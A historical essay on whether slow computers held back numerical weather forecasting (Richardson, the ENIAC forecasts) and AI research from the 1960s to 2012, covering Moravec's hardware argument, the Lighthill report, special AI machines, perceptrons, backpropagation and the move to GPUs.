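The calculation for each cell uses only the neighbouring cells. If a wave can travel beyond those neighbours in one time step, the calculation leaves out effects that should have reached the cell, and errors can grow until they ruin the forecast. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950), which reported the first computer forecasts, puts the speed of gravity waves at about 300 metres per second. At that speed, the longest safe step on Richardson's 200 km grid would be about 11 minutes, but he used a step of three hours.

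The long step did not cause the 145 hPa error, because Richardson calculated only the first rate of change, but it does affect his estimate of the workforce. A forecast in 11-minute steps needs about 16 times as many steps, and if each took the same labour, the workforce would be more than 3 million people rather than 204,800. In 1922, then, nobody knew even roughly how much calculation the method required.

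### The ENIAC forecasts

The American army developed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery firing tables (Weik, 1961). The mathematician John von Neumann thought weather forecasting was an ideal problem for such machines, and he recruited the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group first planned to solve the full equations, as Richardson had tried to do. But the stability condition would have required steps of 15 minutes or less, and ENIAC could not handle the nearly 100 steps needed for a 24-hour forecast. The group also doubted that anyone could measure the imbalance in the winds accurately enough.

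Charney got round both difficulties by simplifying the equations so that they no longer had gravity waves among their solutions. The version the group used on ENIAC describes the air at a single level, roughly 5.5 km up:

spin of the air relative to the ground + spin due to the Earth's rotation = constant, for each moving parcel of air

Meteorologists call this sum absolute vorticity. The wind carries it from place to place, which changes the pattern of wind, and the new wind carries it onward. With the fast waves gone, the time step could be hours long. The forecast needed only one set of starting data, the heights at which the pressure was 500 hPa. The US Weather Bureau already mapped these heights, partly because of the radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument that came into wide use after Richardson's book.

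The grid was 15 intervals by 18, each 736 km wide at the North Pole. Charney and colleagues began with time steps of one hour, then lengthened them to two and then three hours after finding that longer steps made almost no difference to the forecasts. They made four 24-hour forecasts from weather maps of January and February 1949. Each took about 24 hours to run, so the machine could just keep pace with the weather. Much of that time went on handling about 100,000 punch cards, because ENIAC could store only about ten numbers internally. The group thought it could halve the time with practice. Two years later, the Institute's own computer made the same forecast in five minutes.

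Charney and colleagues judged the results by eye. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) re-ran all four forecasts from a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather and compared them with the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface, and the S1 score, which measures errors in the slope of that surface. Lower values are better for both.

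| Starting date | Charney and colleagues' verdict | Error, forecast / no change | S1, forecast / no change | Error with a revised equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Uniformly poor | 113 m / 95 m | 61 / 62 | 107 m |
| 30 January | A number of good features | 99 m / 115 m | 46 / 63 | 89 m |
| 31 January | Better still | 93 m / 89 m | 46 / 58 | 88 m |
| 13 February | Hard to verify for lack of ocean data | 82 m / 81 m | 39 / 50 | 72 m |

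Assuming no change gave a smaller typical error than the computer's forecast in three of the four cases, though in two of them the difference was small. The computer's forecasts had better S1 scores, which measure errors in slopes, in all four cases, and clearly better ones in the last three. Slopes matter more for the weather because they largely determine the wind, so the forecasts had some skill, but they were only a modest success.

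Some of the remaining error was due to the hardware. The storm of 5 January was not much larger than the grid spacing, and ENIAC's memory had no room for a finer grid over a large enough area. But a better method could also have reduced the error, as the last column of the table shows. Lynch re-ran the forecasts with a slightly different form of the equation that keeps a small term the original dropped, and the error fell every time. With this form, the forecasts would have beaten the assumption of no change in three cases instead of one. Because each forecast took ENIAC a day, the team had little time for experiments, and Lynch adds that trying alternatives would have taken considerable effort.

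### How much of the delay was due to hardware

The ENIAC forecasts used a much simpler equation than Richardson's, so they do not show that his method worked once machines were fast enough. Equations close to his came into routine use only in 1966, in West Germany and the United States, and American one-day forecasts improved at once. His method worked only after other people had learned how to control gravity waves in the starting data and how to choose a stable time step.

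Faster hardware might have led to those repairs sooner. Lynch notes that if Richardson had been able to take many short time steps, his forecast would have been noisy but reasonable on average, even with unbalanced data. Anyone who saw a calculation with three-hour steps blow up would probably have tried shorter ones. Charney and colleagues chose their step partly from theory and partly by checking that the calculation stayed stable. Richardson could compute only one forecast, of two columns, and he learned very little from it about what would happen next.

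It is difficult to compare groups with better and worse equipment in the 1920s because everybody calculated by hand. But a simpler calculation had already done better than Richardson's. In 1908 Felix Exner, in Vienna, assumed that the winds were in balance and that the pressure pattern moved east at a steady speed, with an adjustment for heating. His predicted pressure changes over four hours agreed reasonably well with the real ones. Exner's assumptions were too restrictive for general use, but his result shows that the computing power of the time could produce a sensible forecast.

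In 1952 Ragnar Fjørtoft, who had worked on the ENIAC forecasts, published a graphical way to solve the simple equation used in those forecasts on paper. One person could make a 48-hour forecast in four to five hours. *Numerical Forecasting with the Barotropic Model* (Bolin, 1955) reports a trial of this method against the Swedish computer BESK in the autumn of 1954. For the first four days the hand-made forecasts were about as good as the computer's. Then the large-scale wind pattern began to change a great deal, and BESK did better.

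Once forecasters had the right equation, one person with maps and a pencil could sometimes match a machine, which suggests that the lack of a computer was not all that had held them back. Carl-Gustaf Rossby had used that equation in his theoretical work in 1939, but according to Lynch nobody seriously believed that it could predict the real atmosphere accurately. The ENIAC forecasts changed that, so the computer's first contribution was to show that the simple equation was good enough. It later provided calculations that nobody could have done by hand.

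More computing did not always help. American forecasters began routine computer forecasts in 1955 with a three-level model, but it performed poorly and they went back to a single level.

According to Lynch, numerical forecasting in 1922 still needed a better theory of the atmosphere, regular measurements of the upper air and stable methods of calculation, as well as a computer. Richardson's book also attracted little interest. Reviewers were generally polite, but the failed forecast and the impossible workload put people off, and in 1955 the publisher still had unsold copies from the original print run of 750.

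Richardson's full method still required electronic computers, because without them it would have taken 3 million people, more than any government would hire. After 1950, hardware became a more persistent limit. *Weather prediction* (1979), held in the archive of the American weather agency, describes the development of public forecasting as "paced by advances in computer technology".

But new ideas also reduced how much hardware forecasters needed. Von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC calculations would have taken five years by hand. Even if he meant a single forecast, that is about 10,000 working hours, which some 420 people calculating around the clock could have finished in a day. Their forecast would have covered one level of the atmosphere over part of a hemisphere, on a coarse grid, so the figure is only loosely comparable to Richardson's 64,000. A national weather service could conceivably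 have employed 420 people in the 1920s, but nobody yet knew which equation they should solve.

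## AI research on slow computers, 1960–1990

American weather forecasters kept moving to faster computers in the decades after ENIAC, but according to Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), most AI researchers did not. Moravec estimated that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

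The 100,000 follows from his growth rates. Moravec had computers doubling in power every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, which gives

growth from 1960 to 1990 = 2^(20 ÷ 2) × 2^(10 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1,000 × 100 = 100,000

The 1 MIPS comes from his history of the machines that AI laboratories used.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
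|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | about as much as a supercomputer of 1998 | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | no figure | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

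These figures are rough. The VAX was nominally rated at 1 MIPS, but a DEC engineer measured half that. A factor of two hardly matters compared with a factor of 100,000. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec attributes the flat period mainly to funding. In the 1950s sponsors expected large returns from AI, such as automatic translation from Russian, and the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. The early programs had disappointed sponsors by 1960, but the American government kept paying for medium-sized machines because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made it fear another technological surprise. Military research money then fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS model late in the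 decade, but only as a gift from DEC for helping to design it. Funding recovered a little in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it.

Between the 1960s and 1990, the price of 1 MIPS fell several thousandfold, from a few million dollars to $1,000, even before adjusting for inflation. Yet the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec's *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to a chart of AI computers, explains that these machines became cheaper and more numerous as funding fell, which absorbed the gains in efficiency. A supercomputer of 1990 could do about a billion calculations a second, roughly a thousand times what a typical AI program had, so AI was limited more by its budgets than by the chip industry.

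Researchers' own preferences also helped keep AI research on slow computers. In the early 1980s, Raj Reddy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University aimed for a personal workstation for researchers with a speed of 1 MIPS, a megabyte of memory and a million-pixel screen, ideally for about $10,000. They wanted the speed they already had, at a price low enough for everyone to have a machine. Moravec also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

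The flat line doesn't show the gain from no longer having to share a computer. Many people shared a PDP-10, so if twenty programs were running, each got about a twentieth of 1 MIPS. The owner of a Sun-3 had the whole machine. A typical program may therefore have had several times more power in 1985 than in 1975, though computing as a whole grew far more.

### Computer chess

Chess programmers largely avoided the shortage of computing power because computer companies lent them their best machines. A winning program brought its sponsor millions of dollars' worth of free advertising, and IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all supported the work. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec added that chess programs ran on Control Data and Cray supercomputers while the companies were testing the machines before shipping them to weapons laboratories. Oil companies and intelligence agencies also ran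 AI-like programs on large computers, because the results repaid the cost.

Some chess programmers built special hardware. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of AT&T's Bell Labs built Belle, a machine with circuits arranged like a chessboard, which could find every legal move from a position in one step. Students at Carnegie Mellon put similar circuits on chips for a machine called Deep Thought, and IBM's Deep Blue was a larger version of it. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match in 1997, it had 256 such chips and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at

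200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 trillion instructions per second ≈ 3 million MIPS

This rating applies only to chess. For anything else, Deep Blue was worth about 1,000 MIPS.

From 1956 to 1997, the best chess programs' ratings rose from about 800 Elo points to more than 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. At Thompson and colleagues' rate of 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, the growth in search would account for nearly 1,700 points of the 1,900-point gain. But that rate also includes gains from the better programming that came with faster machines. Moravec himself attributes some of the improvement to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

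A program's performance could depend heavily on things other than computer speed, as two early IBM programs show. Alex Bernstein's chess program and Arthur Samuel's checkers program both ran on an IBM 704 in 1958. Bernstein's played very badly, while Samuel's, which learned how to score positions, beat a state champion. Checkers is a simpler game than chess, and Samuel's program could improve with practice.

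### Hanson's objections

Hanson pointed out that if the typical researcher's computer determined the speed of progress, AI would have advanced faster with fewer people and bigger machines. Moravec estimated that moving the computers from 99 percent of AI sites to the remaining 1 percent would have given each of those sites 100 times the power, a lead of about seven years. But he thought the political reaction would probably have cut AI funding by 90 percent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, the change would still have been worthwhile, since a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

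Moravec responded with a simple model. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, and assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase. The power that a dollar buys doubles every year. If fewer researchers share the computer budget, each starts with k times as much power, and the wait is

years until AI = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ k)

| Researchers | Starting power compared with today (k) | Year AI arrives |
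|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Dismissing 99 percent of the researchers would bring AI forward by only six years, because computers improve so quickly anyway. Moravec slightly underestimated the saving. In his example, a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, so dismissing half the staff would also free their salaries. Each remaining researcher could then afford three times as much computing power, not twice as much, but this would bring AI forward by only another seven months or so.

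The model's weakness is that it makes the date depend entirely on hardware, which is the assumption Hanson was questioning. Moravec did not believe the last row. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck, and therefore on having enough people trying. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to specify how the number of successful trials depends on both researchers and computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this relationship in 2025, with inconclusive results. Hanson added that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough.

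Hanson also objected that many researchers had chosen problems limited by knowledge rather than speed. Moravec answered that McCarthy and other pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but maintained that in 1998 computing power determined the pace of progress.

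Hanson's argument was stronger than Moravec's. Moravec's reply makes knowledge a second requirement alongside computing power, and his history of machines offers no evidence that laboratories with faster computers would have gathered that knowledge sooner.

### The Lighthill report and combinatorial explosion

A quarter of a century earlier, British science officials had received a very different explanation for AI's disappointing results. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Science Research Council had helped fund a large AI department at Edinburgh University in the 1960s, but came to doubt that the field was delivering what it had promised. The council asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, for an independent assessment. It published his assessment, with comments from other scientists, in what is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill,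 Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

After a two-month survey, Lighthill approved in principle of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but thought that the general work between them, which he called "building robots", was failing. As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause of AI's disappointments, which was that researchers had not recognised the implications of combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. He wrote that in programs that prove mathematical theorems, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

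Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who defended AI in the same volume, described the growth as follows:

number of paths = n^r

Here n is the number of alternatives at each step and r is the number of steps. Suppose a program has ten alternatives at each step and needs 1,000 instructions to check one complete path. A 1-MIPS computer would check 1,000 paths a second. The table compares it with a computer 100,000 times faster, which matches Moravec's figure for total growth from 1960 to 1990.

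| Steps | Paths | Time at 1 MIPS | Time on a computer 100,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| 8 | 100 million | 28 hours | 1 second |
| 11 | 100 billion | 3 years | 17 minutes |
| 13 | 10 trillion | 317 years | 28 hours |
| 16 | 10 quadrillion | 317,000 years | 3 years |

In 17 minutes the slow computer can search six steps ahead and the fast one only eleven. In general,

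extra steps = log(speed-up) ÷ log(n)

so every additional step needs a computer ten times faster. A better method can do far more. If a program could rule out all but three of the ten alternatives each time, a 16-step search would have only 43 million paths, and the 1-MIPS computer would finish it in 12 hours.

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to Lighthill, McCarthy objected that the field had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that the purpose of heuristics, rules of thumb for narrowing a search, was to reduce it. He admitted that some people had been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems, but he thought the main difficulty was finding ways to represent knowledge of the world in a program. Sutherland agreed that blind search was hopeless and said nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. None of the three treated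 slow computers as the main obstacle.

The argument is sound for blind search, but chess shows that a few extra steps can be worth a great deal. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and Deep Blue looked an average of 14 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). Examining every line to that depth would mean about 4 × 10²¹ positions, which would take Deep Blue more than 600,000 years. Chess programs avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. In the best case it reduces the number of positions to about twice its square root:

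2 × 35⁷ ≈ 130 billion positions

Deep Blue could examine 130 billion chess positions in about 11 minutes. A 1-MIPS computer using the same method, at 16,000 instructions per position, would need 65 years. Deep Blue's search depth therefore depended on both good pruning and exceptionally fast hardware.

McCarthy had thought that master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could easily and flexibly give programs general patterns of play. Deep Blue used grandmasters' knowledge to score positions, but its designers relied mainly on speed. The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, but faster computers overcame enough of it to beat the world champion.

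Lighthill also reported evidence that computers were too slow, but drew few conclusions from it. He wrote that limited computing power was one reason robots worked in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table with coloured blocks. Programs needed discouragingly large amounts of computer time to tell everyday objects apart, even against a plain background. Terry Winograd's program for discussing a table-top world in English, which Lighthill admired, needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation.

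The report did great damage to British AI. An introduction added to later copies describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, and support ended at most universities. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the report was less independent than it appeared. The research council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and his criticisms reflected his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill later claimed that the changes following his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He did not argue in the report that AI lacked computing power, and if anything, the report gave funders a reason not to buy more.

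### Computers built for AI

Some researchers tried to get around the limit by designing computers specially for AI. In 1973 Richard Greenblatt and Thomas Knight began building the Lisp machine at MIT. Lisp, a programming language McCarthy created for AI, ran slowly on ordinary computers because its programs had to check the type of their data as they ran. A simple addition could take five times as long as in other languages. The Lisp machine's circuits made these checks during the addition. The machine also gave each user an entire computer and could hold larger programs than a PDP-10.

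MIT researchers founded two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell Lisp machines. Early models cost roughly $50,000 to $70,000, and the whole industry had sold perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. By 1991, P. T. Withington of Symbolics was defending Lisp machines in *The Lisp Machine*, insisting that they were not dead. Critics had pointed to the collapse of many suppliers, the move towards standard products and the progress of reduced instruction set computer (RISC) processors, which use simple instructions that a chip can carry out quickly. Ordinary desktop computers were soon running Lisp programs faster than the special machines, and the original Symbolics company closed in 1996.

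Danny Hillis developed the idea for a more radical design, the Connection Machine, as a doctoral student at MIT, and helped to found Thinking Machines Corporation in 1983 to build it. The largest version of the second model, the CM-2, had 65,536 very simple processors working at once. Several AI laboratories received smaller CM-2s with 4,096 processors. Moravec used one of these during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 and got about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer.

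Moravec blamed communication between the processors. His program built a map from a robot's sensor readings and repeatedly had to line up two grids in different positions. Each time, the processors waited while data moved between them. Two desktop workstations would have been cheaper and easier to use. Other researchers had similar trouble, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. The next model, the CM-5, had a better network, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project Moravec knew of could afford. The National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, bought a large one for $25 million in 1991. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994.

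Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the much larger Fifth Generation project in 1982, as a ten-year programme to build computers that used many processors to reason by logical rules. It aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, while a typical workstation managed about 100,000. The ministry spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. The project's engineers built several working parallel computers and made important contributions to parallel programming, but the project failed commercially and did not produce the promised advance in AI. Ordinary workstations and personal computers soon overtook its special hardware.

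The project did prompt other countries to fund AI. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion on computers and AI between 1983 and 1993. Britain began its Alvey Programme in 1984 and used it to revive the AI research that had declined after the Lighthill report.

Ordinary computers won largely because their makers improved them so quickly. Moravec recalled that special machines for computer vision usually took about five years to become usable, because the hardware and the software that translated programs for it both had to work. With computer power doubling every 18 months,

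2^(5 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 10

so a special machine had to start out ten times faster than an ordinary one merely to be level with it five years later. Moravec adds that computer companies cut the time needed to bring out a new generation from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. A company selling a few thousand Lisp machines had far fewer sales over which to spread the cost of each redesign. Chess was an exception because its basic operations never change, so Deep Blue's designers could build on Belle's circuits two decades later.

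### How far slow hardware explains the stall

Some methods succeeded later mainly because computers were faster, most clearly in computer vision. Moravec describes programs that found three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. Only this slowness kept robots from using them. At 10,000 MIPS, the same calculation would take less than four seconds.

Slow computers were less of an obstacle to programs that could run overnight or longer. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP settled a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have been possible but would have taken almost five years, and a researcher who waits that long for each result cannot learn much from failed attempts. Moravec and others also ran programs on a few dozen workstations at once over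 holidays, so a patient researcher could sometimes use far more computing power than one desktop provided.

In speech recognition and reading, the successful programs differed more from the earlier ones. Programs that read print on 10 MIPS computers relied on hand-designed features, while those that appeared above 100 MIPS could learn new typestyles from examples. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, which recognised continuous speech from any English speaker in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Faster computers made this kind of learning practical, but speed alone would not have made the older programs succeed.

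General reasoning fits Moravec's explanation worst. In 1998, after AI programs had become hundreds of times faster, Duch still listed representing complex knowledge and collecting enough facts to imitate common sense among AI's classical problems. Moravec could reply that 500 MIPS was still far below his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a human brain. That may be right, but it means that the experience of the 1990s could not settle whether slow computers had held back reasoning in the way it could for vision.

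Comparisons between groups at the time are also mixed. Chess programmers had far better hardware than most AI researchers and made steady progress, which supports Moravec's argument. But the sponsorship and prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and engineers, and the game has exact rules and a clear measure of success. The Fifth Generation project had a generous budget and achieved much less, but this doesn't refute Moravec, because its special hardware did not stay ahead of ordinary computers for long.

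In the 1973 volume, Sutherland estimated that much British work was about seven years behind the three leading American laboratories, and thought that no British group would get far without a PDP-10. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, disputed this judgement of British research but wanted the same computer, mainly because American researchers had written their programs and programming languages for it. British groups needed a PDP-10 mostly to build on this software, and a faster computer that could not run it would have been much less useful to them.

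The Americans also had far more people. Michie estimated that their effort was at least twenty times Britain's. Sutherland advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million on British AI immediately, because there were too few first-class researchers to use it. He wanted to send young scientists to America for training and to have a PDP-10 waiting for them when they came back.

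## Neural networks and the wait for faster hardware, 1958–2012

Most AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s followed rules written by programmers. Some researchers wanted machines that learned from examples instead, so they built neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain. A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. To train the network, a researcher shows it examples, compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A network that recognises photographs may have millions of weights and need a million examples, so training it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

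Interest in neural networks collapsed in the mid-1960s. It revived in the 1980s, but most AI researchers kept using other methods until 2012. People often blame slow computers for both delays, but the evidence is weak for the 1960s and much stronger for the years after 1986.

### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. It had a grid of light sensors, a middle layer of units that each received signals from a few sensors, and response units that gave the answer. Only the connections to the response units were adjustable. A response unit worked like this:

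output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

Each x is the signal from a middle unit, and each w is the weight of its connection. After every example, the weights changed by a simple rule:

change in weight = η × (correct output − actual output) × x

The small number η sets the size of each step. The rule strengthened the connections that had carried a signal if a response unit stayed off when it should have switched on, and weakened them if the unit switched on by mistake. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do the task, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

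The Mark I, built by Rosenblatt's group, had 512 adjustable weights, each a dial that a small motor turned, and it filled a room (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). A machine with thousands of weights would have been impractically large, so Rosenblatt urged other engineers to find a better way to make weights. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff invented the memistor, a resistor about a centimetre long that they adjusted by electroplating, and their group built a machine with 1,000 weights. A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built a larger machine with magnetic cores.

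A programmer could also simulate a network on an ordinary computer, but Rosenblatt warned in 1960 that as the number of connections grew, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues quote this warning (*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, 2020) and conclude that academics abandoned much of the work because they lacked enough computing power.

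### Why perceptron research collapsed

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what these networks could do. The simplest example is exclusive-or, a task in which the output must be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that the two inputs go straight to one response unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The unit must meet four conditions:

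| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

The two middle conditions mean that w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is more than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights will work, so a network of this kind can't compute exclusive-or on today's faster hardware any more than it could in 1969.

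An extra layer solves the problem, because a middle unit can detect that both inputs are 1 and switch the output off. Specialists knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable way to train more than one layer. When the answer is wrong, it isn't obvious which middle units caused the error. Widrow told Olazaran that the Stanford group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and members of the SRI group described the same failure. Olazaran interviewed them around 1989, when the importance of the training problem was well known, so hindsight may have affected their answers. But Rosenblatt had included it in a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, and Nils Nilsson of SRI discussed it in a 1965 book.

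Slow hardware is probably not why early researchers failed to solve the problem. Backpropagation, the method researchers adopted in the 1980s, can learn exclusive-or with a network of only nine adjustable numbers. If training took 10,000 examples at 3,000 instructions each, a 0.5-MIPS computer would finish in a minute. Faster computers would have let people try more ideas, but the machines they had could easily have run a small demonstration.

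Thompson and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Léon Bottou, who judged that computer vision needed far more computing power than 1960s technology could provide. So even if Widrow had found backpropagation in 1962, hardware would soon have limited the useful applications of neural networks.

Neural network researchers were also short of money. The US Office of Naval Research, which supported Rosenblatt, had about $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. According to Olazaran, symbolic AI researchers at ARPA-funded centres also monopolised access to computers.

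A bigger budget might not have saved the perceptron. Yovits, who had managed the Navy's programme, thought a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff, a later Navy official, thought it too easy to conclude that Rosenblatt would have made more progress with more money. Both men had a reason to defend their decisions, but the training problem supports their view. A machine with a million weights would have been no use in a network with several layers if nobody knew how to adjust those weights.

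Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and that the book put a stop to them. But the groups at Stanford and SRI had already given up by about 1966. Widrow moved on to antennas that learned to ignore interference, a task that needed only one adjustable unit. SRI hired one of Minsky's students and switched to symbolic AI. Minsky had been criticising perceptrons since the late 1950s, so the rivalry could have hurt perceptron research well before the book came out.

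Olazaran's own explanation is sociological: a scientific controversy ends when one side gathers more allies and resources than the other can match, and he argues that the winner looks technically superior only afterwards. This helps explain why proofs about networks with one trainable layer discredited the whole approach, even though Minsky and Papert had only an intuitive judgement about networks with more than one. The explanation is less convincing for Widrow, who believed in neural networks and had built the hardware for them, but gave up because the training did not work.

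### Backpropagation and small networks

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, although other people had found versions of it earlier. The method replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so a small change in any weight produces a small change in the network's error. It then works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to calculate how much each weight affects the error, and adjusts them all:

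new weight = old weight − η × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

With the mathematical obstacle gone, researchers began to calculate how long they would have to wait for hardware. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain in real time would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. Computing costs had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected that much power to cost $3 million by about 2015. His forecast was too cautious, because by 2012 about 630 graphics cards, costing roughly $315,000 in total, had the same combined peak speed, and the neural network that changed the field that year used only two of these cards.

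Meanwhile, small networks did well on small problems. Researchers at Bell Labs trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. These networks scan every part of an image with the same small set of weights, so they need far fewer weights than if each part had its own. LeNet-5, the best known, appeared in 1998 with about 60,000 weights and read images of 32 by 32 pixels. Banks used a system based on such networks to read several million cheques a day.

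Most computer vision researchers still preferred to design their systems by hand. In a new prologue to a reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks. They say many researchers in the 1980s wrongly concluded that deep networks, those with many layers, were too hard to train. In their view, these networks needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".

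Prejudice played a part, but hand-designed systems have an advantage when data is scarce. Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affect the result. A model given only those ten needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model that includes all 1,000 needs 1,500. A standard technique for reducing the influence of unnecessary factors lowers this to 175, though it saves much less computation. With enough data, the flexible model becomes more accurate than an expert's model that has one of the ten factors wrong. The simulation uses a much simpler kind of model than a neural network, so it is only an analogy, but it shows why neural networks could do worse than hand-designed systems in 1995 and still overtake them by 2012.

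Slow computers could also make a good method look bad. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, point out that simple models had beaten newer, more complex ones at spelling correction and predicting text. The simple models won because they were fast enough to train on far more data.

### Chips built for neural networks

Several companies tried to sell faster hardware for neural networks. Intel's ETANN chip of 1989 stored 10,240 weights as electric charges and did its sums by adding currents. A separate computer usually had to calculate the weights, so the chip did little to speed up training. The CNAPS chip from Adaptive Solutions was digital and had 64 simple processors working at once, which made it suitable for training too.

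Neither design spread widely. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that neural-network chips had no consumer market to pay for their development. Like the makers of Lisp machines, the companies that built these chips had too few customers to keep their hardware ahead of ordinary processors.

The laboratories that bought these chips made no breakthrough in the 1990s comparable to that of 2012. This is not good evidence that neural networks lacked more than hardware, because the chips were still far too small. Intel's held about one six-thousandth as many weights as the network that succeeded in 2012.

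### The move to GPUs

GPUs had the market that the specialised chips lacked, because people bought them to play video games. A GPU draws a picture by doing the same arithmetic for many pixels at once. This design also suits neural networks, because each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results without waiting for the other units in that layer. Ordinary processors had stopped getting much faster by the mid-2000s, which made the parallel design of GPUs more attractive.

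Raina and colleagues used an Nvidia graphics card with 240 simple processors to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns in images without labels. Training ran 12 to 72 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, with the largest networks gaining most. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. For a network with about 100 million weights, training time fell from several weeks to around a day.

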